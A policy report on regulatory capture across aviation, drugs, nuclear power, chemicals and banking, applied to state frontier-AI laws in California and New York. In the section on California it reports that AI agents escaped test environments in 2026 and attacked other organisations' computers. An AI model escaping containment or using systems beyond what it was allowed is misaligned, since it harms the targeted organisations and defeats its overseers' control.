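The case for capture is stronger where FAA officials knew the facts. Managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a survey of the FAA's certification staff, 56% said that external influence on the agency was excessive and affected safety. After Congress called for changes to certification in 2012, a Boeing official co-chaired the committee whose recommendations led the FAA to expand delegation. Aviation authorities in other countries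 also delegate, so delegation alone does not prove capture.

China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did. Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, the agency then delegated less and began vetting each new representative at the main manufacturers. It also required companies to report any interference with their representatives' work.

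In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, two months after Boeing delivered the aircraft. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories ineffective. Inspectors had carried out more than 300 audits in three years, though FAA policy required only 54. But they chose what to examine based on their own experience, and they rarely visited outside the weekday first shift. Boeing had reported 34 allegations of undue pressure on its representatives, and the FAA had closed only 14, after an average of 335 days.

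The auditors also criticised an attempt by FAA officials to let Boeing resume certifying its own finished aircraft, which the agency had stopped in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. The official who drafted the request, made in August 2023, cited a steady improvement in quality. The auditors analysed the same official's data and found that problems per 737 inspection were rising by an average of 0.091 a month, or nearly three over the whole period. The FAA had inspected the 787 only three times. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when the panel blew out.

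The FAA gathered better evidence before it let Boeing certify aircraft again. From September 2025, FAA staff and Boeing's representatives did the certifying in alternate weeks. After eight months the FAA (2026) reported comparable findings from both, and it returned the task to Boeing on 20 July 2026. Alternating weeks is a reasonable way to compare two groups of inspectors, but everyone at Boeing knew about the trial, and the representatives may come under more pressure now that FAA staff no longer take every other week.

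On 20 October 2026 the FAA certified the MAX 10, the first airliner to meet the full requirements of the 2020 Act, according to Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026). The approval set deadlines for safety changes to other 737s, including a system to deal with erroneous sensor readings. Airlines have until October 2029, 11 years after the first crash, to update existing MAX aircraft. The FAA's shortage of staff extends beyond its oversight of Boeing. In February the inspector general found that the agency had too few inspectors to oversee United Airlines' maintenance, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources 'Insufficient' to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026).

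### Drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no special legal independence. It belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services, and the president can dismiss its commissioner at will. But a company cannot market a new drug until the FDA approves it, so a drug stays off the market if the agency does nothing. Congress required evidence of safety in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. It required evidence of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve thalidomide.

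In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Daniel Carpenter argues that episodes like this gave the FDA a reputation for expertise and for protecting the public, which became a source of power. Doctors, legislators and judges deferred to the agency. Drug companies did too, partly because they would need its approval again. A politician who attacked the FDA on a company's behalf risked appearing to support unsafe medicine.

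Concern for its reputation can also make an agency too cautious. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, the victims and the press will blame it, but patients who suffer because a useful drug is late may never know the delay hurt them. In the 1980s AIDS activists made those delays visible, and the FDA gave patients faster access to experimental treatments. An agency's concern for its reputation protects the public best when the people watching it care about both dangerous approvals and harmful delays.

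Drug companies also wanted faster decisions. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge them fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted review deadlines. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that fees fund 65% of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates the terms with industry every five years and reports to companies on whether it has met its deadlines. AI Now argues that this weakens the FDA and risks giving industry leverage over it.

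A company pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee buys speed more directly than it buys approval. Faster reviews may still have reduced safety. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data.

The revolving door raises similar doubts. AI Now gives the example of Scott Gottlieb, who joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation as FDA commissioner. In office he had promoted biosimilars, near-copies of complex biological drugs, and Pfizer is a leading maker of them. But biosimilars also lower prices for patients, so his support for them is weak evidence that the prospect of a job influenced him.

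The most disputed recent case is Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials because an early analysis suggested they would fail. When more data came in, one trial showed that patients on a high dose declined more slowly, while the other still showed no benefit. FDA staff worked closely with Biogen on the application, and the two presented a joint briefing document to the agency's outside advisers. In November 2020 the advisers voted on whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Of the eleven, ten voted no and one was uncertain.

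The FDA approved Aduhelm anyway in June 2021. It used an accelerated procedure because the drug removed a protein called amyloid from the brain, which the agency considered reasonably likely to help patients. Three advisers resigned, and Biogen set a price of $56,000 a year. Staff of two congressional committees later called the approval process "rife with irregularities". They reported that the FDA and Biogen had held more than 100 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges within a year.

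These contacts make capture plausible, but other explanations are possible. Patient groups had pressed hard for approval, and some officials may have believed the amyloid theory. A similar drug, lecanemab, later modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial. If the officials adopted Biogen's view of the evidence by working alongside its scientists, that would resemble what Kwak calls cultural capture.

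Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, limited the damage. It had no say in the approval, but it decides what it will pay for, and in 2022 it restricted coverage of Aduhelm to patients in clinical trials. Few people could afford the drug without coverage, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024. Congress also strengthened the FDA's power to require companies to start a confirmatory trial before receiving accelerated approval.

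### Nuclear power

Medicare could judge Aduhelm independently because it had not helped to develop the drug. American nuclear power began without that separation. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from its hazards.

Companies wanted permits to build reactors and a limit on their liability for accidents. Congress granted the limit in 1957. But in the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission was often keener on nuclear power than the electricity companies were. It had its own reasons to be lenient, so its conduct does not clearly fit a definition of capture that requires action by the industry.

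The AEC's treatment of the Fermi reactor near Detroit shows the conflict. In 1956 its own committee of safety experts doubted there was enough evidence that the reactor could operate safely at that site. The AEC withheld the committee's report and granted a construction permit. Part of the reactor's core melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. In the early 1970s, long public hearings on emergency cooling systems revealed that some of the AEC's own researchers doubted its proposed safety standards.

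Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and gave research and promotion to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy. Congress acted partly out of distrust of the AEC and partly because the oil crisis of 1973 had created support for an agency that would develop many sources of energy.

The NRC has up to five commissioners, who serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. Industry fees cover most of its budget. It inherited many of its staff from the AEC. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC's work.

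A later case at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio looks more like capture that weakens regulation. In 2001 NRC staff wanted the plant to shut down by the end of the year so that its owner could check for cracks. The agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the coolant. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had decided to wait in large part to reduce the owner's costs.

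Other critics accuse the NRC of excessive caution. It charges applicants by the hour, so a slow review costs them more, and it authorised no new power reactors between 1978 and 2012. But growth in demand for electricity had slowed, borrowing costs had risen, and companies cancelled dozens of reactors that they already had permission to build. Two reactors that the NRC authorised in Georgia in 2012 opened about seven years late at more than twice their original budget, largely because of construction problems. Long reviews can keep out start-ups, but they are evidence of entry-barrier capture only if established companies sought them.

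Recent presidents and Congress have pushed the NRC to move faster. A 2024 law required it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation standards and overhaul its regulations. In June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause.

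An 18-month deadline does not by itself make a review lax, and the pressure came more visibly from the president than from companies, though some companies did want change. Last Energy, a reactor start-up, had joined Texas and Utah in suing the NRC over its licensing rules in December 2024. In another order, Trump told the Department of Energy to speed up test reactors under its own authority, without an NRC licence. The department therefore both promotes nuclear power and approves the safety of those reactors, a dual role the AEC had before 1974.

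### How closely the cases resemble frontier AI

The agencies differed in several ways that could affect capture:

| Agency | Mandate | In-house expertise | Visibility of failure | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAB | Promote airlines; control routes and fares | Enough to judge fares | Low until reformers compared fares with California's | 11 trunk carriers by the 1970s |
| FAA | Safety; also promotion until 1996 | Far less than Boeing's | High for crashes, low for factory defects | One American maker of large airliners |
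| FDA | Safe and effective drugs | Strong | Slow for harmful drugs, low for delays | Hundreds |
| AEC | Promotion and safety | Strong, with national laboratories | Low, because it kept doubts secret | A few reactor makers, dozens of power companies |
| NRC | Safety, with more stress on speed since 2024 | Strong | High for accidents, lower for near misses | A few reactor makers, dozens of power companies |

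Five agencies are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature, and writers on capture study them partly because something went wrong. Still, these cases suggest that in-house expertise protects the public only if the experts can make their findings known and their superiors have to answer them. The AEC had excellent scientists but suppressed their doubts, and FAA managers overruled engineers who understood the risks.

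Separating promotion from regulation also helped less than its supporters hoped. It was worthwhile, because the AEC's mandate to do both had given it a reason to hide bad news. But the promotional outlook persisted after the AEC was abolished, and Congress had told the FAA to stop promoting aviation 21 years before the agency approved the 737 MAX. An agency with no duty to help a company grow can still depend on that company's staff and information.

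The FAA's relationship with Boeing is the closest parallel to frontier AI. In both cases a few companies hold most of the expertise, change their products under commercial pressure and know about test results that the government has not seen. An AI agency that relied on a developer's employees to certify that developer's models would risk repeating the FAA's failure with MCAS. Amodei has proposed having outside evaluators work in developers' offices. The developer would at least not pay their salaries, but they would still need access to the right tests.

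Aviation also had corrective mechanisms that AI may lack. Investigators could recover flight data and identify MCAS as a common factor within months, and foreign regulators could ground the aircraft over the FAA's objections. If a model helped someone plan an attack, it might be much harder to trace the harm to the failure of a particular safeguard. Foreign governments could block a model on their own territory, but that would do little about a danger that spread across borders.

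The FDA is powerful because companies cannot sell a drug without its approval. AI Now points out that AI has no comparable approval requirement, and that a law creating one would first have to define what counts as entering the market. A frontier model could also do harm inside the developer's own systems before it was sold, so developers would need approval at an earlier stage. Drugs are easier to regulate in part because their chemistry stays the same after approval, while a developer can alter a model every few weeks. The FDA also deals with hundreds of companies, so it can reject one company's product without endangering the whole industry.

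The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB)'s history is of little use for judging safety regulation, but it does show a risk of licensing. If an AI agency could decide who may train a frontier model, established developers would have the same reason to influence it as the trunk airlines had to influence the CAB. Reformers were able to expose the CAB's failings by comparing the airlines it regulated with those outside its control. A single national licensing system for AI would rule out such a comparison within the country, although foreign developers might still provide one.

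Of the three industries, nuclear power is most like frontier AI in the scale of possible harm and in the government's ambitions for it. The AEC wanted the United States to lead the world in a strategic technology, and many politicians now want the same for AI. An AI regulator inside a department with that goal could become lenient even if no developer lobbied it.

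## How has divided authority fared in chemicals and banking?

The CAB, the FDA and the NRC each regulated their part of an industry largely alone. Authority over American chemicals and banks has been more divided. Congress took 40 years to overhaul a weak law on industrial chemicals, partly because so many people had to agree on the replacement. Several agencies supervise banks, and a large lender that disliked its supervisor could sometimes switch to another.

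### Lobbying on 98 issues

If every change has to pass several veto points, lobbyists should find it easier to keep a policy than to change it. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, measured how often each happens in Washington. To avoid famous cases, which are rarely typical, they sampled organisations from federal lobbying reports, favouring the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

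Policy stayed the same on almost seven in ten issues over the first two years, and on six in ten after four years. The changes that did occur were usually large.

On average, businesses spent about six times as much on lobbying as citizens' groups and had more than twice as many allies among party leaders and White House officials. Yet spending was a poor predictor of who won. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52% of the issues where the comparison was possible, and the side that gave more to election campaigns won on 47%. The only resource consistently linked with success was having allies in the middle ranks of government, such as committee chairs, and that link was weak.

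Baumgartner and colleagues explain this mainly by competition. A strong push for change tended to bring out strong opponents, and rich groups often worked alongside poor ones. One side was much richer on only 19 of the 98 issues. The status quo survived on six of the seven issues where its defenders were the richer side, and policy changed on five of the twelve where its challengers were, barely above the 40% rate for all issues. Money may therefore help more in defending the status quo than in changing it, though 19 issues are too few to be sure.

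These findings do not show that lobbying is harmless. Existing policy reflects earlier lobbying, so a firm that won an exemption decades ago only has to keep it. The sample also probably undercounts disputes that agencies and courts settle without Congress. Many proposals failed because nobody in government made time for them, so the results do not show how much of the inertia came from vetoes.

Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts these findings with work by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that the positions of the most prominent lobbies predicted policy far better than public opinion did. Both results could be right, because Gilens and Page asked whose wishes policy matches, while Baumgartner and colleagues asked whether the richer side wins an active dispute. A lobby that mostly defends policies it already likes would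 look very powerful by the first measure but ordinary by the second.

### Forty years of a weak chemicals law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict industrial chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk". But companies could list the chemicals they already sold, and everything on the list stayed on the market without EPA review, according to LIMSWiki's *Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976*. The consumer website NonToxicLab puts the number of these chemicals at roughly 62,000.

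The EPA had to prove that a listed chemical was dangerous; the manufacturer did not have to prove that it was safe. Before the EPA could order a company to run tests, it generally needed evidence of risk or of widespread exposure. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted only five existing chemicals that the EPA had restricted under the Act. Congress had singled out one of them, the family of compounds known as PCBs, in the statute.

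Asbestos was the Act's biggest test. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule that would have banned almost all products containing it. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The Act required the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection, and the court held that the EPA had not shown why milder measures would fail. The agency did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under that part of the Act until after Congress amended it.

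The ruling is poor evidence of capture, because the judges were interpreting a demanding statute. The 25 years that followed are a more plausible case, since the industry benefited as long as Congress left the statute alone. Senator Frank Lautenberg introduced a reform bill in 2005 and stronger versions in later years. The industry opposed these bills, and the Senate never voted on them. But for much of the 1990s, few legislators were trying to change the law. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, only delay that the industry deliberately caused could count as capture.

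The industry's position shifted once states began to restrict chemicals on their own, retailers dropped some products, and the EU started in 2007 to require safety data from manufacturers. In 2009 the industry's main trade association, the American Chemistry Council, called for a modernised federal law. Congress passed one in 2016, under a Democratic president and Republican majorities in both chambers, with only 12 votes against it in the House.

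*Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (Yen and Bowers, 2021) attributes the reform partly to long-standing concern that the EPA could not get enough information or regulate effectively. The new law removed the "least burdensome" requirement and directed the EPA to judge a chemical's risk without considering the cost of restricting it. The agency also had to review existing chemicals by set deadlines and reach a safety finding on each new chemical before a company could sell it.

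In return, the industry got limits on state power. Once the EPA sets the scope of its evaluation of a high-priority chemical, states generally cannot restrict that chemical until the agency finishes the evaluation or misses its deadline. The EPA's final decision then overrides most state restrictions that cover the same risks and uses. These limits do not apply to state restrictions from before April 2016 or to action under some older laws, such as California's Proposition 65.

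Veto points in Congress had therefore protected the industry's favourable position, while the states had undermined it by acting without Congress. In exchange for the reform, the states gave up some of their freedom to act alone, and supporters of a single federal standard for AI also propose such a trade.

### How the 2016 reform has held up

Ten years later, the stronger statute has produced few secure rules. The solvent methylene chloride shows why. In 2020 the EPA examined 53 uses of it and found that 47 posed an unreasonable risk. Under President Biden the agency began judging the chemical as a whole instead of use by use, and stopped assuming that workers wore protective equipment. A 2024 rule then phased out all but 13 uses.

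On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit unanimously threw out the rule, according to National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026). The judges held that the Act requires a separate decision on each use. They also found that the EPA had ignored evidence about protective equipment, treated almost any risk as unreasonable, and failed to seriously consider alternatives to a ban. The chemicals law firm Bergeson & Campbell called the decision the most influential under the Act since the asbestos case in *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026).

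The rule might not have lasted even if it had survived in court. In September 2025, under President Trump, the EPA had already proposed going back to use-by-use decisions and changing its treatment of protective equipment. Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026) reports that the agency sent the final version to the White House for review on 4 November 2026, and suggests that companies in favour of the changes request a meeting with the reviewers. The veto points that make a statute hard to repeal do little to stop an agency from reinterpreting it.

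Veto points can even protect an agency's decision, because opponents must get a reversal through more than one chamber of Congress. After the EPA delayed a deadline for manufacturers to report on PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals", Senate Democrats tried to overturn the delay. The Senate voted them down in August 2026, with Susan Collins the only Republican to support them (Borst, 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*).

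Asbestos regulation has fared better. In 2024 the EPA prohibited several uses of chrysotile, the most common form of asbestos, 33 years after its earlier defeat. Industry groups challenged the new rule as unlawful, while unions and health groups challenged it as too weak. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges because no group had proved that the rule harmed it or its members (National Law Review, *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*, 2026). The rule remains in force, but the court did not decide whether it was lawful.

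The industry has also asked Congress for help. Early in 2026, Republicans in both chambers published drafts that would loosen the Act. According to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*, the Senate draft would let the EPA clear a new chemical that was "not likely to" present an unreasonable risk, while current law requires the agency to find that it will not. Several Democrats were willing to speed up reviews, but none fully supported the draft.

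Congress put off the amendments as the midterms approached. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers (Aidala, 2026, *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*). Veto points will probably now protect the stronger law, as they protected the weak one before 2016.

The EPA's funding is less secure. Its authority to charge chemical companies fees runs only until 11 December 2026 under a temporary extension, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). If Congress does nothing, the fees stop, which gives anyone who can block renewal bargaining power. The agency is already short of staff. In March, Michal Freedhoff, a former head of its chemicals office, told senators that about a quarter of EPA staff had left in the past year.

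### Why two regulators can be harder to capture than one

A state can divide power among regulators as well as among lawmakers. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) return to the problem of a firm that offers an agency favours for hiding evidence. They assume that regulators will collude whenever they gain from it, and ask whether the legislature does better with one regulator that sees everything or with several that each see part of the firm's private information.

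Suppose a company has two secrets, one about its running costs and the other about its building costs. Hiding one is worth $20 million to the company if the other comes out. Hiding both is worth $80 million, because the legislature then knows neither. As in the earlier example of a suppressed test, the company must spend $4 to give officials a benefit they value at $1.

A single regulator that knows both secrets also knows that its silence is worth $80 million to the company. The company could offer it benefits worth up to $20 million, so the legislature would need to offer a $20 million reward to keep it honest.

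Now suppose that each secret has its own regulator, and neither regulator knows what the other has found or will report. One regulator's silence is worth $60 million to the company if the other secret stays hidden, but only $20 million if the other secret comes out, and the company will always claim that it will come out. A regulator that wants to be certain of a deal can therefore ask the company to spend at most $20 million, which is worth $5 million to the regulator. A $5 million reward for each regulator would keep both honest, and the two rewards together would cost half as much as rewarding a single regulator.

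The saving depends on that caution, because Laffont and Martimort obtain their result when regulators make only offers that the firm would accept whatever private information it has. In the example, a regulator that risked a refusal could demand the full $60 million. Two regulators that shared all their information could also behave like one, even though sharing information is otherwise good practice.

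*Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) finds another drawback of separation in a related model, where separate regulators reduce the firm's rent but make production less efficient.

### Supervisors who take turns

American banking offers an unusually clean test of whether a second regulator makes a difference. A bank chartered, or licensed, by a state answers both to that state's banking agency and to a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. At many of these banks, the state and federal supervisors take turns conducting examinations, 12 or 18 months apart. Both rate the bank's soundness on the same scale, called CAMELS, from 1 for the strongest banks to 5 for those closest to failure.

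It is normally hard to tell whether a regulator is lenient or just oversees sound banks. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by following the same banks as they alternated between two supervisors. The law fixed the timing in advance, so neither the banks nor the supervisors could arrange for a lenient examiner in a bad year. If ratings regularly fell under one supervisor and rose under the other, the supervisor was the likely cause. According to *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* in American Banker, the sample covered state banks with under $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010.

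Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, according to the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators*. State supervisors then reversed part of the effect by upgrading banks more often. In a 2012 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues found that the same banks reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower returns on assets under federal supervisors than under state supervisors.

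A tougher rating is not necessarily more accurate, but the 2013 version found that the more lenient a state supervisor was towards a bank, compared with the federal supervisor, the more likely that bank was to be in severe distress later. States with lenient supervisors also had more bank failures. This comparison between states is weaker evidence, because the rotation does not rule out other differences between them, such as a local property crash.

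The reason for the leniency is less clear. The 2012 version suggested that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between states. A year later, Agarwal and colleagues attributed the gap to the supervisors' staff and budgets and their concern for the local economy, and found no support for the revolving door as a cause. A state official who goes easy on a bank to keep credit flowing to local businesses may be making a mistake, but that doesn't mean the industry has captured the official.

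The second supervisor was useful either way, because it could catch problems that the first had tolerated. But alternation also made a bank's standing depend partly on which supervisor was examining it. Agarwal and colleagues warn that such inconsistency can delay corrective action and raise banks' operating costs. All the banks in the study had two supervisors, so the results cannot show how a single supervisor would have performed.

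### Banks that chose their supervisor

A bank could not choose its next examiner within the rotation, but it could leave the system by changing its charter. In 2007 Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender, exchanged its national bank charter for a federal thrift charter, a licence for institutions that mostly make home loans. The plan covered $88.9 billion of assets, according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS*. The change moved Countrywide from the supervision of the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, to that of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS).

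Countrywide's executives felt pressured by their existing supervisors, and the OTS promised more flexible oversight, according to the news report *Regulator failed to rein in banks' risky practices* (2008).

The OTS had a financial reason to welcome a large lender. Congress had created the agency in 1989 after an earlier crisis among savings institutions, or thrifts, and fees from the firms it supervised funded its work. Each fee depended partly on the firm's size, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the report of a Senate investigation. Washington Mutual, the largest thrift, provided 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue.

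In Laffont and Tirole's terms, a firm that can switch regulators has a cheap way to reward one. A bribe or a future job would cost the firm extra, but it has to pay some agency a supervision fee anyway. It can legally and openly choose which agency gets the fee by staying or leaving.

The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* argues that both the OTS and the OCC came to see banks as customers and avoided decisions that might drive them away. The Center, an advocacy group, was arguing for a new consumer agency at the time. Few banks switched between state and federal charters in any year between 1990 and 2004, and most of those that did were merging with another bank. But this is also consistent with the Center's claim, since the largest banks would seldom leave a supervisor that never upset them.

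From 2004 to 2008, OTS examiners repeatedly found serious problems with lending and risk management at Washington Mutual, a firm the agency could not easily afford to lose. The bank promised to fix them and did not, and the OTS took no enforcement action until the losses had reached billions of dollars, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC concluded in *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* that two informal actions in 2008 were too weak to compel the bank to change. In September 2008 Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in American history.

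The examiners had the expertise to see the danger, so ignorance does not explain the delay. The OTS may have delayed because it depended on fees, because its officials sincerely believed in light regulation, or because any supervisor is reluctant to upset a profitable bank in a housing boom. Congress abolished the OTS in 2011 and gave most of its work to the OCC, which is also funded by fees but no longer has the OTS as a rival.

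### Watching the same firm or competing for it

Two regulators can thus make it harder or easier for a firm to win lenient treatment, depending on whether it has to satisfy both. Suppose a lender would have to spend 10 to win leniency from one supervisor and 40 to win it from another. If both watch the lender and either can act alone, it has to spend 50. If the lender can choose its supervisor, it spends only 10. A single supervisor that took 25 to win over would be harder to influence than two the lender could choose between, but easier than two it had to satisfy together.

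Letting firms choose their supervisor can also make leniency easier to get, because a supervisor that fears losing fees may offer it before anyone asks. Countrywide's move fits this pattern closely. A frontier developer that could pick its own private verifier would have a similar advantage.

Washington Mutual is a harder case because two agencies did watch it. The FDIC insured its deposits and served as back-up regulator, so it had a strong interest in preventing a failure. It saw the risks growing, but the OTS, the bank's main supervisor, resisted and sometimes impeded its examinations. Under an agreement between the agencies, the FDIC could not freely examine a bank that the main supervisor rated as sound. Investigators later found that the OTS had focused more on keeping the FDIC away from Washington Mutual than on regulating it, according to American Banker's *Pitiful OTS Blamed for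 WaMu's Fall*. The bank had to satisfy only the OTS because the FDIC could not examine it independently.

State banks under the rotation could not escape as easily. Federal examiners looked at their loans directly, on a fixed schedule, and gave a separate rating even if the state had been satisfied a year earlier. This limited the effect of lenient state supervision but did not end it, because the state examined the bank again the next time. A bank could still apply for a national charter, so the rotation was never a pure case of shared supervision.

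Chemical companies had little choice of regulator before 2016. A firm that sold the same product nationwide could not avoid California's rules by basing itself in Texas, so the strictest states had influence well beyond their borders. That made a federal deal attractive to the industry, and preemption of state rules then reduced the number of authorities that could act on the same chemical.

One proposal in Congress would go further and give manufacturers some choice of regulator. The House draft of January 2026 would let the EPA exempt a new chemical from review if another member country of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, had already approved the activity, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026). This could save the EPA from repeating good work done abroad. But if the agency granted such exemptions routinely,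 manufacturers could seek approval first in whichever member country had the least demanding review.

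## What have veto points done to frontier AI rules so far?

States have moved faster than Congress on frontier AI, as they did on chemicals. California, New York and Illinois have safety laws for the largest developers, while Congress has passed nothing comparable. Governors and legislative leaders stopped or softened several of the stricter state bills. But the industry and its allies needed a new federal law to override the states, so the veto points in Congress worked against them.

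### California's veto and what followed

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes, keep the ability to shut their models down and undergo outside audits. OpenAI, Meta and several Democrats in Congress opposed it, while Elon Musk and some prominent AI researchers supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

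Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, had told the newspaper that the fate of such a bill could depend on how persuasive his last caller was. He vetoed it that September. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses, but it rarely does so.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, also selects models by the computation used to train them. The bills differ more in what they require. SB 53 makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but leaves out SB 1047's audits, shutdown capability and clearer liability for harm. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls SB 53 a compromise that requires transparency instead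 of giving the state control.

Between the two bills, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report. Stein and Harris (2025) complain in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* that the report hardly discussed liability and came out too late in the legislative year for a new liability bill. They think the governor delayed liability rules by at least two years, whether he meant to or not.

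Anthropic was the only major developer to endorse SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press found that legislators cut the bill's fines, narrowed its whistleblower protections and removed third-party audits in late amendments, after industry lobbyists had objected to earlier drafts. The legislature refused to release its correspondence, so the public doesn't know who asked for which change.

One of those changes, which soon mattered, narrowed the duty to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Under the final text, a developer has to report the theft only if someone dies or is injured as a result, a condition the earlier text did not include. In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. In September Newsom asked state agencies how to widen the reporting duty to cover such losses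 of control.

He also asked for advice on outside evaluators and a "kill switch", two ideas from the bill he had vetoed. The same month he signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent AI audits and a register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In November his expert panel recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported. Legislators can introduce bills on this when they return on 7 December. California has returned to ideas from the vetoed bill, but the 2024 veto gave developers more than two years without those duties, while models became far more capable.

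### New York's rewritten act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill and use the time to negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that legislators agree to pass later in return for her signature (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). This procedure gives her more influence than a simple veto would, because she can negotiate changes to a bill as well as reject it.

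Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, opened the negotiations by replacing the bill's text with language almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators won back some of what she had removed. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office oversees them. But the sponsors lost a ban on releasing unsafe models, and the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The duty to report stolen weights also narrowed to match California's.

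Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) recounts. Legislators had the stronger position during the three months in between, because the stricter original would have taken effect if they had passed no amendment. They still passed the agreed amendment, probably because they would need the governor's signature on many other bills.

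OpenAI had pressed Hochul to follow California. Leading the Future attacked Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly, and another group backed by Andreessen's firm spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements against the bill. On the other side, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser, attended by AI experts and engineers, that brought in nearly $250,000 for Hochul's re-election campaign. Hochul also raised funds in San Francisco with help from a major backer of Leading the Future.

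The amended RAISE Act meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture better than the later campaign against Bores does. The amendments brought the text closer to what OpenAI wanted, and companies and investors worked openly to change it. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the states' governors. The escapes of 2026 support the view that the public needed earlier warnings than either law requires.

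Hochul may still have had her own reasons. Matching state laws are cheaper to comply with, and she did not want to drive AI companies out of New York. Newsom's office denies that any one group determined his decisions. It is plausible that industry capture weakened the rules, but the negotiations that could settle the question remain private.

### Illinois and "reverse federalism"

Lehane calls OpenAI's strategy "reverse federalism". Congress had not set national rules, so OpenAI encouraged large states to copy one another's laws until they amounted to a national standard. He took the idea from data privacy, where technology lobbyists had secured nearly identical laws in many states.

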